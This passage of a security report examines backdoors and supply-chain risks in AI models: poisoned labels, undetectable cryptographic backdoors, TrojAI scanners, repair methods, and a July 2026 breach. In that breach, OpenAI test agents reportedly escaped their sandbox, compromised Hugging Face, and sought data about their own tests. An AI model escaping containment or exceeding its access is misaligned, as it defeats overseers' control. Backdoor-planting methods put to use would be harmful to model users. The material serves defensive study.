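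Safer formats exist, including Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. It stores weights but no instructions, so loading a Safetensors file can't run hidden code. However, a backdoor in the weights themselves would survive conversion to the format.

Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that 44.9% of popular model repositories on Hugging Face contained pickle files. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in only 9.3%. Both studies counted repositories with at least about 1,000 downloads a month, but *DITTO* covered only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. The gap suggests that new publishers have largely moved to safer formats, although differences in how the two teams identified pickle files may explain some of it. The higher figure is more relevant to an army that builds on older models.

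Since 2022, PyTorch has included a loader that refuses to carry out any instruction not on an approved list, and it made this loader the default in 2024. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend secure formats and safe loading, and write that these methods rarely have significant downsides. But of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 contained a model that PyTorch's safe loader would reject. Kellas and colleagues built a more flexible loader, which blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded about 80% of the harmless ones. However, Qin and colleagues point out that it rejected 36 of the 51 harmless models from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors and a likely starting point for software that finds vehicles. An engineer whose model will not load is tempted to switch the protection off, and the developers of at least one library have done this for all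 their users.

The alternative is to scan the file before loading it. Hugging Face uses a scanner called PickleScan, which wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. At that rate, if one file in 1,000 were malicious and the scanner always caught it, an engineer who scanned 1,000 files would get one real warning and about 250 false ones, and would probably start to ignore the warnings. PickleScan and two other scanners also could not examine one group of malicious files at all, because they did not recognise how the files were packaged, although ordinary loading software did.

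Qin and colleagues report that their scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their collection, with false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. Because they assembled the collection themselves, other researchers still need to test the scanner on attacks its designers had not seen.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Safe formats and good scanners also do little against an intruder who can replace a model's weights on the site where everyone downloads them. Otherwise unrelated integrators depend on Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

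On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced a break-in to part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a system of autonomous AI agents carried out the whole intrusion. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other computers as well as write text. The company did not know whose agents they were, and reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

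The models had been taking internal cybersecurity tests, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they exploited weaknesses in shared systems to get around those controls, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity. The models' actions went against the goals of the tasks OpenAI had given them, and the head of Hugging Face said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident also affected Modal Labs, another technology company.

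Hugging Face said that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. Later accounts said that the agents had also reached five customer datasets, a database and some source code repositories. The customer datasets appeared to relate to AI tests, which suggests that the agents wanted information about the tests they were taking. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models or datasets, or the small applications that users host on the site.

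That finding comes from a company with a strong interest in reassuring its customers, but the finding has had some outside scrutiny. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks (OpenAI, 2026). Even so, a lack of evidence of tampering does not prove that the agents could not have tampered with anything.

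The breach is therefore a reason to worry about how many people rely on Hugging Face, not a reason to distrust the models there. These agents seem to have had no interest in altering models. A hostile intelligence service with the same access might have made that its main aim, and a single altered vision model could have reached every integrator who downloaded it afterwards. Comparing the file's hash with the one on the site would not necessarily reveal the change, because an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace its hash.

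An integrator can reduce this dependence by keeping its own copy of each model and storing the model's hash somewhere else. Some companies run mirrors, which are local copies of a whole repository, but a mirror that accepts every change automatically would accept an altered model too.

### Updates and isolated networks

Armed forces keep many of their systems on networks with no connection to the internet, which defeats some of the attacks above. On such a network, the fake torchtriton package could not have sent out the files it stole, and the XZ attacker could not have reached the login program from outside.

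Isolation does not stop code that can do its damage locally. A malicious model file can delete or alter data without a connection, and a painted mark in front of the camera can trigger a backdoor in the weights, also without a connection. Isolation also does not keep out software that staff bring in deliberately. The integrator assembles the detector on internet-connected computers, and somebody then carries the finished product to the isolated side, along with any malicious code that a compromised build server has put in it.

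Fixes have to follow the same route. Suppose each of an army's drones visits a depot every six months, with the visits spread evenly over the year. If testing a fix takes a month, the average drone receives it four months after publication and the last one after seven. The enemy can read about the flaw as soon as the fix is published, and can learn from a single captured drone which versions the others probably run.

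Skipping this testing is risky because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a new graphics driver can change a model's numerical results, and AI systems tend to fail without any error message. A detector with a mismatched component may keep drawing boxes around objects, but less accurately. Users of a hosted model may have no chance to test updates, because the supplier decides when to change the model. In one test, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users had no way to return to the earlier version.

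Operators of civilian infrastructure face similar difficulties. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) describes how those running systems such as power grids and water supplies must keep old equipment working continuously and have little time for testing. Military practice may be better or worse, but a unit on operations is unlikely to have more freedom to switch its equipment off.

Delaying updates can also protect an army. The false torchtriton was exposed within a week and the XZ backdoor within a few months, so an army that waited six months to install each new version would have avoided both. The same rule would leave known flaws open for six months, so it makes sense to install urgent security fixes quickly and delay other updates. Someone still has to use new versions early to find such problems. Freund found the XZ backdoor only because he was running a pre-release version of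 Linux.

A security flaw can remain after a software update if the old model file is still in use. Keras, a library for building models with TensorFlow, once allowed certain model files to run code when loaded, and its developers later added a safe mode to prevent this. Smith and Ingram warn that newer versions still fall back on the vulnerable behaviour when they open a file from an older version. An army that updates Keras on a ten-year-old system but keeps the original model file may therefore still have the flaw.

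## Why a compromise may leave no trace

The attacker hid the XZ Utils backdoor well, but once Freund suspected the package, anyone could find the extra lines by comparing the released version with the public code. Altered software often leaves evidence of this kind, such as changed code that someone can read, a file that no longer matches its published hash, or a server log entry for a login by an unfamiliar account. Investigators can recognize each of these by comparing it with a normal state.

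Altered training leaves investigators much less to compare than altered software does. Suppose a labeller has marked 250 of the hypothetical army's truck pictures as cars. Training spreads the effect of those wrong labels over perhaps 10 million weights, and nobody can pick it out by reading the model file. There is also no correct version to compare the file with, because nobody can say what a given weight in a vehicle detector ought to be, the way a programmer can say what a line in a compression tool ought to do.

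### Why training again gives a different file

The army could ask a second laboratory to train the detector again from the same data and compare the two files. They would almost certainly differ, even if everyone had been honest, because computers round their results, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

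Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics processor may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial results in a pattern specific to that hardware, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains. Even on a single device, the way data is arranged in memory can change the order of addition, according to *Verde* (2025).

These tiny differences grow because each training step starts from the result of the last. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares short training runs that shared a starting model and a seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Their losses matched for the first two steps and differed from the third step onward. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to very different final models. More precise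 arithmetic reduces the variation but does not eliminate it, according to research on image networks cited in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

Training can be repeated exactly with enough effort. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method that reproduced seven models exactly, one of them commercial. It also cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which considers the problem overstated and solvable by careful engineering. According to PyTorch's guidance, developers can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across different processors or versions. *Verde* presents a software library that makes operations run in the same order on all hardware. For large language models, the cost of a second training run is another obstacle.

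If the army paid for an exact repeat of the training run and the files matched, it would know that the weights came from the stated data, code and seed and had not been edited afterwards. The match would not expose the 250 false labels, because both runs would have used them.

### What a matching hash proves

A file's hash changes if even one bit of the file does. Suppose a labeller enters false labels in March, the integrator trains the detector in April and hashes the file in May, and the army installs it on its drones in June. If somebody swaps the weights on the way to the army, the hash will not match. But the false labels had already affected the weights when the integrator hashed the file, so an unaltered copy will pass the check on every drone for as long as the army uses it.

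A matching hash proves only that the file is unchanged since somebody hashed it. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, but doesn't show that the file was sound when they approved it. NCSC-NZ and its partners hope for more from methods, still in development, that would record every change to a dataset since its creation. Such a record would help investigators, but a bribed labeller's entries would look like ordinary labelling work.

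### Why passing tests proves little

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 pictures. The chance that 10,000 random test pictures include none with the trigger is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

The army would need about 300,000 labelled pictures for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. Even then, it could overlook the failure. If each picture shows one truck and the detector normally misses 1% of trucks, the detector will miss about 3,000 in that test, including the one with the trigger.

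Engineers often use a related rule for a system that has passed every test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests with no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%.

The calculation assumes that the pictures in the field resemble those in the test. An enemy who knows that a white cross triggers the backdoor can paint one on every truck. The detector might then miss nearly all of them, and the 0.03% figure would still be correct for pictures like those in the test.

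*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted backdoors in simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing images. The backdoors worked in 97% to 100% of attempts. On the clothing images, the largest drop in ordinary accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, when a fifth of the training data was poisoned. Random forests, which had the highest ordinary accuracy on both datasets, were also among the easiest models to backdoor.

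The integrator's own training records would look normal too. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that a backdoored model has low error on the corrupted training data as well.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers with two possible answers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

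Write h for a model from honest training and h̃ for one with the backdoor. For any input x, someone with the key can quickly calculate a very similar input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model h̃ from the honest model h appreciably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. Whether a backdoor can be detected depends heavily on what the inspector can see.

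| What the inspector can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | The planted clique problem is hard |

The construction uses digital signatures to hide the backdoor from an inspector who sees only the model's outputs. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the model's answer. A tester without the secret key would have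 to forge a signature to trigger the change.

This construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on them. An inspector who also has the weights still can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, but may notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder, because that person can also run every test that uses only outputs, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out. The 2022 proof uses a simple network that calculates

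h(x) = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. The program chooses gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them, so training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer uses the customer's data and the agreed training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. The trainer hides a pattern in them so that adding one secret set of numbers to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which changes the answer.

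Detecting the pattern would be at least as hard as finding short distances in lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problem being hard. The version for ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs zero when its input is negative, relies on how hard it is to find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

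### How far the theorem reaches

The proof shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that the backdoors described in earlier sections are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors made by poisoning training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can pick out the poisoned examples.

When inspectors have the weights, the 2022 result applies only to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that pre-trained models do not meet this condition. The army's detector has many layers, and training has changed the weights in all of them. The 2022 paper describes its result as a "proof-of-concept".

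The triggers are also precise digital changes. Camera noise and image compression would probably destroy a signature hidden in the last digits of a picture's pixel values. Error-correcting codes could make it less fragile, but nobody in these studies has applied such a trigger to a physical object such as a truck. The attack seems better suited to someone who can alter image files before the detector receives them.

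Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network so that further training does not change it. This would protect a backdoor from fine-tuning, but an integrator would probably notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

Researchers have since tried to extend the theorem. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers larger networks, but assumes that honest developers also scramble their models with a technique that is still impractical. Two papers from 2026 make stronger claims. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports an extension to commonly used kinds of pre-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* claims to construct backdoors that no test could find, however much computing power it used. Other researchers have had little time to check either paper. If their results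 hold up, buyers can no longer take much reassurance from the original theorem's restriction to simple networks.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who plants a backdoor through the labels of poisoned data cannot make its trigger rule too complicated for a defender to work out. The model has to learn the rule from examples during training, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it in the same way.

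Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger was a large number at a single secret position. After 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models largely memorised their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance on new lists.

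The proof does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which an army is unlikely to have before the first attack.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In principle, a user can remove a backdoor from a model whether or not anyone can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for doing this and compares it to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

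The paper illustrates the method with a faulty addition program that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, including, say, 17 + 25. Instead of asking for that sum directly, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and has the program calculate 17 + 40 = 57 and 25 − 40 = −15, then 57 + (−15) = 42. If each of the three steps has a 15% chance of error, the whole calculation is right about 61% of the time. The user repeats it with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be correct. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 17 + 25 gains nothing, because the user never asks that question.

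The method works because the answer to one addition question is related in a known way to the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. These methods can magnify the original model's errors. With the basic method for linear formulas and 1,000 input numbers, the original model must usually be 20,000 times as accurate as the answer the user wants.

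No such formula is known for recognising a truck from pixel values, so the army cannot yet clean its detector this way. The 2024 paper calls its evidence preliminary and does not establish whether common real-world data has a suitable structure.

The 2022 paper suggested a simpler defence, which runs the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. A malicious trainer can also corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen one, according to the 2024 paper.

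### Investigating after a failure

Suppose the detector misses a column of trucks that then attacks the army's positions. Investigators would want the pictures, the model's weights and the version numbers, but the drone may have crashed behind enemy lines. If it sent back only the boxes the detector drew around objects, to save radio bandwidth, nobody has the pictures of the trucks it missed. The surviving logs would probably show the software running normally, because a backdoor doesn't cause an error message.

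The failure could also have more ordinary explanations. It might have snowed for the first time that winter, the enemy might have changed its camouflage, or the training data might have contained too few trucks of that type. These are all probably more common than sabotage, so investigators have good reason to consider them first and may stop once one fits. The accidental weaknesses that Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans make sabotage even harder to identify, because a detector that has wrongly learned to rely on roads can fail in the same way as a sabotaged one.

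The remaining evidence is split among organisations with reasons not to share it. The army's pictures are classified, and the integrator may treat its training records as trade secrets. The labelling subcontractor may be the only one that knows who labelled which picture. The publisher of the vision model has no contract with the army and may be in another country. Any of these firms could lose business if it turned out to be at fault. The army might not even warn an allied navy that uses the same vision model, because the enemy might then learn that its trigger had worked.

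Some methods try to trace a model's bad answer back to the training examples that caused it. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), several of them need gradients saved during training, which developers of code-writing models do not keep. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that the training program uses to adjust the weights. For a detector with 10 million weights, one gradient takes about 40 megabytes, so saving one at each of 100,000 training steps would take 4 terabytes, which is practical. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the same number of steps would take 2,800 terabytes.

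Finding the altered pictures does not identify the attacker. The labeller's account might have been stolen, or the labeller might be an invented person, like Jia Tan. Linking a real person to a government is even harder. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution as immature and costly, and notes that poisoning can lie dormant until a crisis. By then the subcontractor may have deleted its records or gone out of business.

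### Traces that can survive

A compromise may leave no trace, but many would leave at least one of these.

| Trace | Survives if | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and labels | The integrator kept the exact set it used | False labels, and the accounts that entered them |
| An early hash | Somebody stored it away from the file | A later change to the weights |
| The publisher's original model | A copy is still available | Which weights somebody changed before uploading it again |
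| Build and login records | They are on a machine the attacker could not reach | Who changed the software or weights, and when |
| Pictures from the mission | The drone sent or stored them | What the missed vehicles had in common |
| The weights in use | Another drone or the integrator has the same file | How the detector responds to a suspected trigger |
| Messages, payments and witnesses | Investigators can get access to them | Whether somebody acted deliberately |

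The weights usually survive the loss of a drone because the rest of the fleet has the same file, and a matching hash confirms that the copies are identical. If several missed trucks had a white cross, the investigators could add crosses to 1,000 pictures of trucks that the detector finds correctly. If the detector then found only 50 of those trucks, they would know that the cross was the cause. They could then search the million training pictures for crosses. If there were none, the public vision model would be the most likely source.

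Weights can also contain statistical oddities, which Reese and colleagues found easier to detect in small models than in large ones. If the trigger is more complicated than a single mark, pictures recovered from several incidents might provide the examples that Kaneko's method needs.

Investigators looking for evidence of intent need records of what people did. Przymus and Durieux could reconstruct the takeover of XZ Utils because the project's mailing list and change history were public. A labelling firm's internal messages are usually private, so investigators would need the firm's cooperation, a contract that gives them access or a court order that applies in the firm's country.

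## How well hidden backdoors can be found and removed

A buyer who inspects the vehicle detector before any attack does not know whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger it, whereas investigators know what to test for after an attack by trucks with white crosses. The US research programme TrojAI began in 2020 to develop software that could find a backdoor by examining the finished model. Its teams had the weights and could run the model, but they did not have the training data. The hypothetical army is in roughly the same position with the public vision model.

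### How TrojAI ran its tests

To test a scanner, a program that looks for backdoors, researchers need models they know to be clean or backdoored. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 such models, about half with a backdoor, according to Reese and colleagues. The models ranged from small malware detectors to language models with 9 billion weights. NIST planted the backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning their training pictures.

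Research teams competed in rounds, each on one kind of model. NIST published some of the models with the answers and kept the others secret. NIST ran the teams' scanners on machines with no network connection, so nobody could inspect the secret models by hand or help a scanner that got stuck. A team could resubmit about every twelve hours and might have gradually tuned its scanner to the secret models, so most rounds had another secret set to check for this.

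A scanner estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor. TrojAI first scored these estimates with a formula that penalizes confident mistakes. For a backdoored model, an estimate of 1% received a penalty of 4.6 points, while an estimate of 50% received only 0.7. Teams learned to avoid extreme estimates, which improved their scores but not their ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones. TrojAI then changed its main measure to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher probability than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner gets 1.

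### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. The scanner learns from hundreds of models labelled as clean or backdoored. It reduces each layer of these models to a few summary numbers, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and learns which combinations tend to go with a backdoor. It then calculates the same numbers for the suspect model and uses them to give it a score.

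A team at the University of California, San Diego, explained why a backdoor can show up in the weights. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier call everything a "car". The last layer must then accept a much wider range of internal signals as "car" than it does for any other class, so the weights leading to "car" often have an unusually large sum. The team looked for such a sum with a standard test for outliers:

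Q = (gap between the extreme value and its nearest neighbour) / (gap between the largest and smallest values)

If the sums for five classes are 10, 11, 12, 12 and 30, Q is 18/20, or 0.9. For five values, statisticians commonly treat anything above about 0.71 as suspicious.

Comparing weights across models is harder because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves their weights to different places in the file but doesn't change the model's answers. One team therefore sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing them. On small networks that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87.

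Weight analysis is fast. One team's scanner checked all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. But weight analysis needs many similar models to learn from, and an army buying an unusual vehicle detector may not have them.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. For an image classifier, the scanner takes clean pictures of one class, such as trucks, and chooses a wrong answer t, such as "car". It puts a random patch on every picture and calculates how to change the patch to make "car" more likely. This is the same calculation as in training, except that it changes the patch instead of the weights. The scanner repeats it many times to make this sum small:

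average loss(f(x with patch; w), t) + λ × size of the patch

The number λ sets how heavily the scanner penalizes large patches. Almost any classifier will classify a truck as a car if the patch is big enough to cover the truck with a picture of a car. If a tiny patch causes this error on nearly every truck, the model probably has a backdoor.

The scanner has to repeat the search for every pair of classes. With 60 classes, as in the xView satellite dataset, there are 3,540 pairs (60 × 59). Object detectors take even longer to scan because they consider many possible boxes in each picture. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per detector on average, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes.

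ODSCAN, a scanner from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, cut this to a few hundred seconds. It tries each promising combination briefly, drops those that make little progress and considers only polygonal patches. On 594 object detectors, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted in small steps. For large language models, the same researchers developed BAIT, which looks for the attacker's chosen reply instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence also teaches it a strong link from each word of that sentence to the next. BAIT therefore tries every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model confidently continues with the same sentence whatever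 the question. Its average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods.

### Results, and what happens as models grow

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in five rounds.

| Type of model | Date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text models | January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
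| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | No figure | 1.00 |

Of the models tested, the object detectors are the most like the army's. In the August 2022 round, they all came from two designs and one dataset, which made it easy to learn from the weights what a clean detector looks like. In the February 2023 round, which mixed designs and datasets, weight analysis did much worse and trigger inversion only slightly worse. NIST also ran scanners from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Many that had done well in their own round did badly in the others, although one team's scanners became more general over time.

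Weight analysis becomes less accurate as models grow. One study found this drop while keeping the dataset and type of trigger the same. In a larger model, the backdoor can be spread across more weights, so no single weight needs to stand out. Large models are also expensive to train, which leaves fewer example models for developing detectors. NIST released 1,000 models for its first image round but only 12 for the language-model round of April 2024.

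The main problem with trigger inversion is the size of the search. A vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments allows 30,000⁵, or about 2 × 10²², possible triggers that are five items long. BAIT avoids this search, but only if the backdoor produces a fixed reply. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code does not produce one.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection methods obsolete, yet four scanners detected backdoors in them with a perfect AUC of 1.00. The secret test set for that round had only 12 models, and NIST had accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University later ran the same four scanners on models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round with smaller text models, weaker backdoors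 made little difference, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If a painted mark has an independent 30% chance of hiding each truck in a column of ten, it has a 97% chance of hiding at least one. Attackers can also design backdoors to evade the usual forms of trigger inversion. One of TrojAI's own teams did this by changing how sharply a model reacts to small changes around its trigger. TrojAI's scanner results do not contradict the theorem on undetectable backdoors, because NIST did not plant backdoors of that kind.

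### Backdoors that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because of natural Trojans, which are accidental weaknesses in clean models, such as a model's reliance on roads to recognise trucks. One of the programme's studies looked for them in models that identify places in overhead images, comparing errors by time of day, cloud cover and location. For military facilities, performance on pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from performance at other times by about 14 standard deviations. This was the largest difference among the many time windows the researchers tried, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. But an enemy who learned which hours were worst for the model could move equipment then, without any access to the supply chain.

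It is hard to tell planted weaknesses from natural ones by how often they fool a model. ODSCAN found that patches could fool object detectors without backdoors more than half the time. When it searched for planted triggers, the patches it recovered often worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

Ex-Ray, a tool by the same group, distinguishes planted backdoors from natural features by comparing the neurons they work through. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose signals, when swapped between images of trucks and cars, make the model confuse the two. If a suspicious patch works through mostly the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural, because the patch is probably imitating a car. A planted white cross should work through other neurons. Adding Ex-Ray improved one existing scanner's accuracy by between 17% and 41%.

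Even a perfect version of Ex-Ray would show only that a weakness is unusual, not that someone planted it, because a labelling error could also create an unusual weakness. Alarms about natural Trojans are not entirely false, since an enemy can exploit them as well. But if the army rejected every model with a natural Trojan, it might have no models left to buy.

### What an alarm is worth

About half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor, but the share among models on sale is presumably far lower. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is compromised, and that a scanner catches 90% of the compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 compromised ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

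90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8%.

In a test like TrojAI's, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Its AUC would be the same in both cases, because AUC does not depend on how rare backdoors are.

| Compromised models | Clean models wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 67% |
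| 1 in 2 | 5% | 95% |

Nobody knows the real share of compromised models, so the 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. On these figures, an alarm still raises the probability of a compromise eighteenfold, and a clean result lowers it from 0.1% to about 0.01%. If a second scanner of the same quality also flags the model, and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability rises to about 24%. In practice, a natural Trojan might well cause a false alarm in both scanners.

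The false alarms become a bigger problem as more models are scanned. An army that checks 20 vehicle detectors should expect one false alarm, which its engineers can investigate. Hugging Face would get about 135,000 if it scanned all 2.7 million of its models.

The engineers also need something to investigate, and trigger inversion produces a patch that they can print, stick on a truck and photograph. Weight analysis produces only a score. One TrojAI team suggested screening models quickly with weight analysis and checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion. This would save computing time, but it would miss any backdoor that weight analysis misses.

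### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspicious model may waste months of work, so TrojAI also tested ways to repair one. It scored them by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × P₁/P₀

Here A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and P₀ and P₁ are the model's ordinary performance before and after. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

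The best result for image classifiers came from the research institute SRI, which trained an additional network to compare the model's internal signals for a new picture with those for 300 reference pictures, and to correct them if they looked wrong. Triggers then worked only 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 96% or higher. Reese and colleagues give the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for a simple method that deletes suspicious weights. However, SRI's network was trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with patch triggers, so the backdoors it learned from were much like those in the test. The method also leaves the backdoor in the model's weights, so anyone who copies the model without the additional network gets the backdoor too.

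Selective Amnesia, another of the programme's methods, changes the model's weights. It trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until the model loses both its real task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the real task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. None of these contains the trigger, so the backdoor should not return.

Language models were much harder to repair. In a snapshot of the results from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average in the models it repaired. An entry with the same name as NIST's sample code scored 0.45, with triggers working 76% of the time. Another entry reduced the trigger success rate to about 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a four-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

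Reese and colleagues conclude that removing backdoors completely is still an unsolved problem. Repairs usually reduce ordinary performance somewhat, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor. More importantly, NIST could calculate fidelity only because it had planted the triggers and so knew them. An army that does not know the trigger cannot measure A₁. Even if it finds one trigger and removes its effect, the model may have another.

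### Language models since the TrojAI report

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is more hopeful than TrojAI's final report, which is dated less than two weeks earlier. Its scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. When the researchers prompted backdoored models with the formatting marks that normally structure a chat, the models often reproduced pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner splits this text into candidate phrases and tests whether each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the reply unusually predictable, as a trigger would. It requires no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

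According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of them on average would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. For backdoors that produce insecure code, which have no fixed reply, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Microsoft warns that the scanner needs access to the weights and is no "silver bullet". Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images, so the result does not help the army with its vehicle detector.

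An inspector does not always need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor, which may make the search easier. Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger was often enough, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words sometimes worked too. But not every phrase with a similar meaning works. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a reconstruction of one of the Sleeper Agents models, whose trigger contains the word "deployment". The search turned up related phrases such as "you are now deployed", which would have given an inspector a good clue but no proof, because none of them activated the backdoor.

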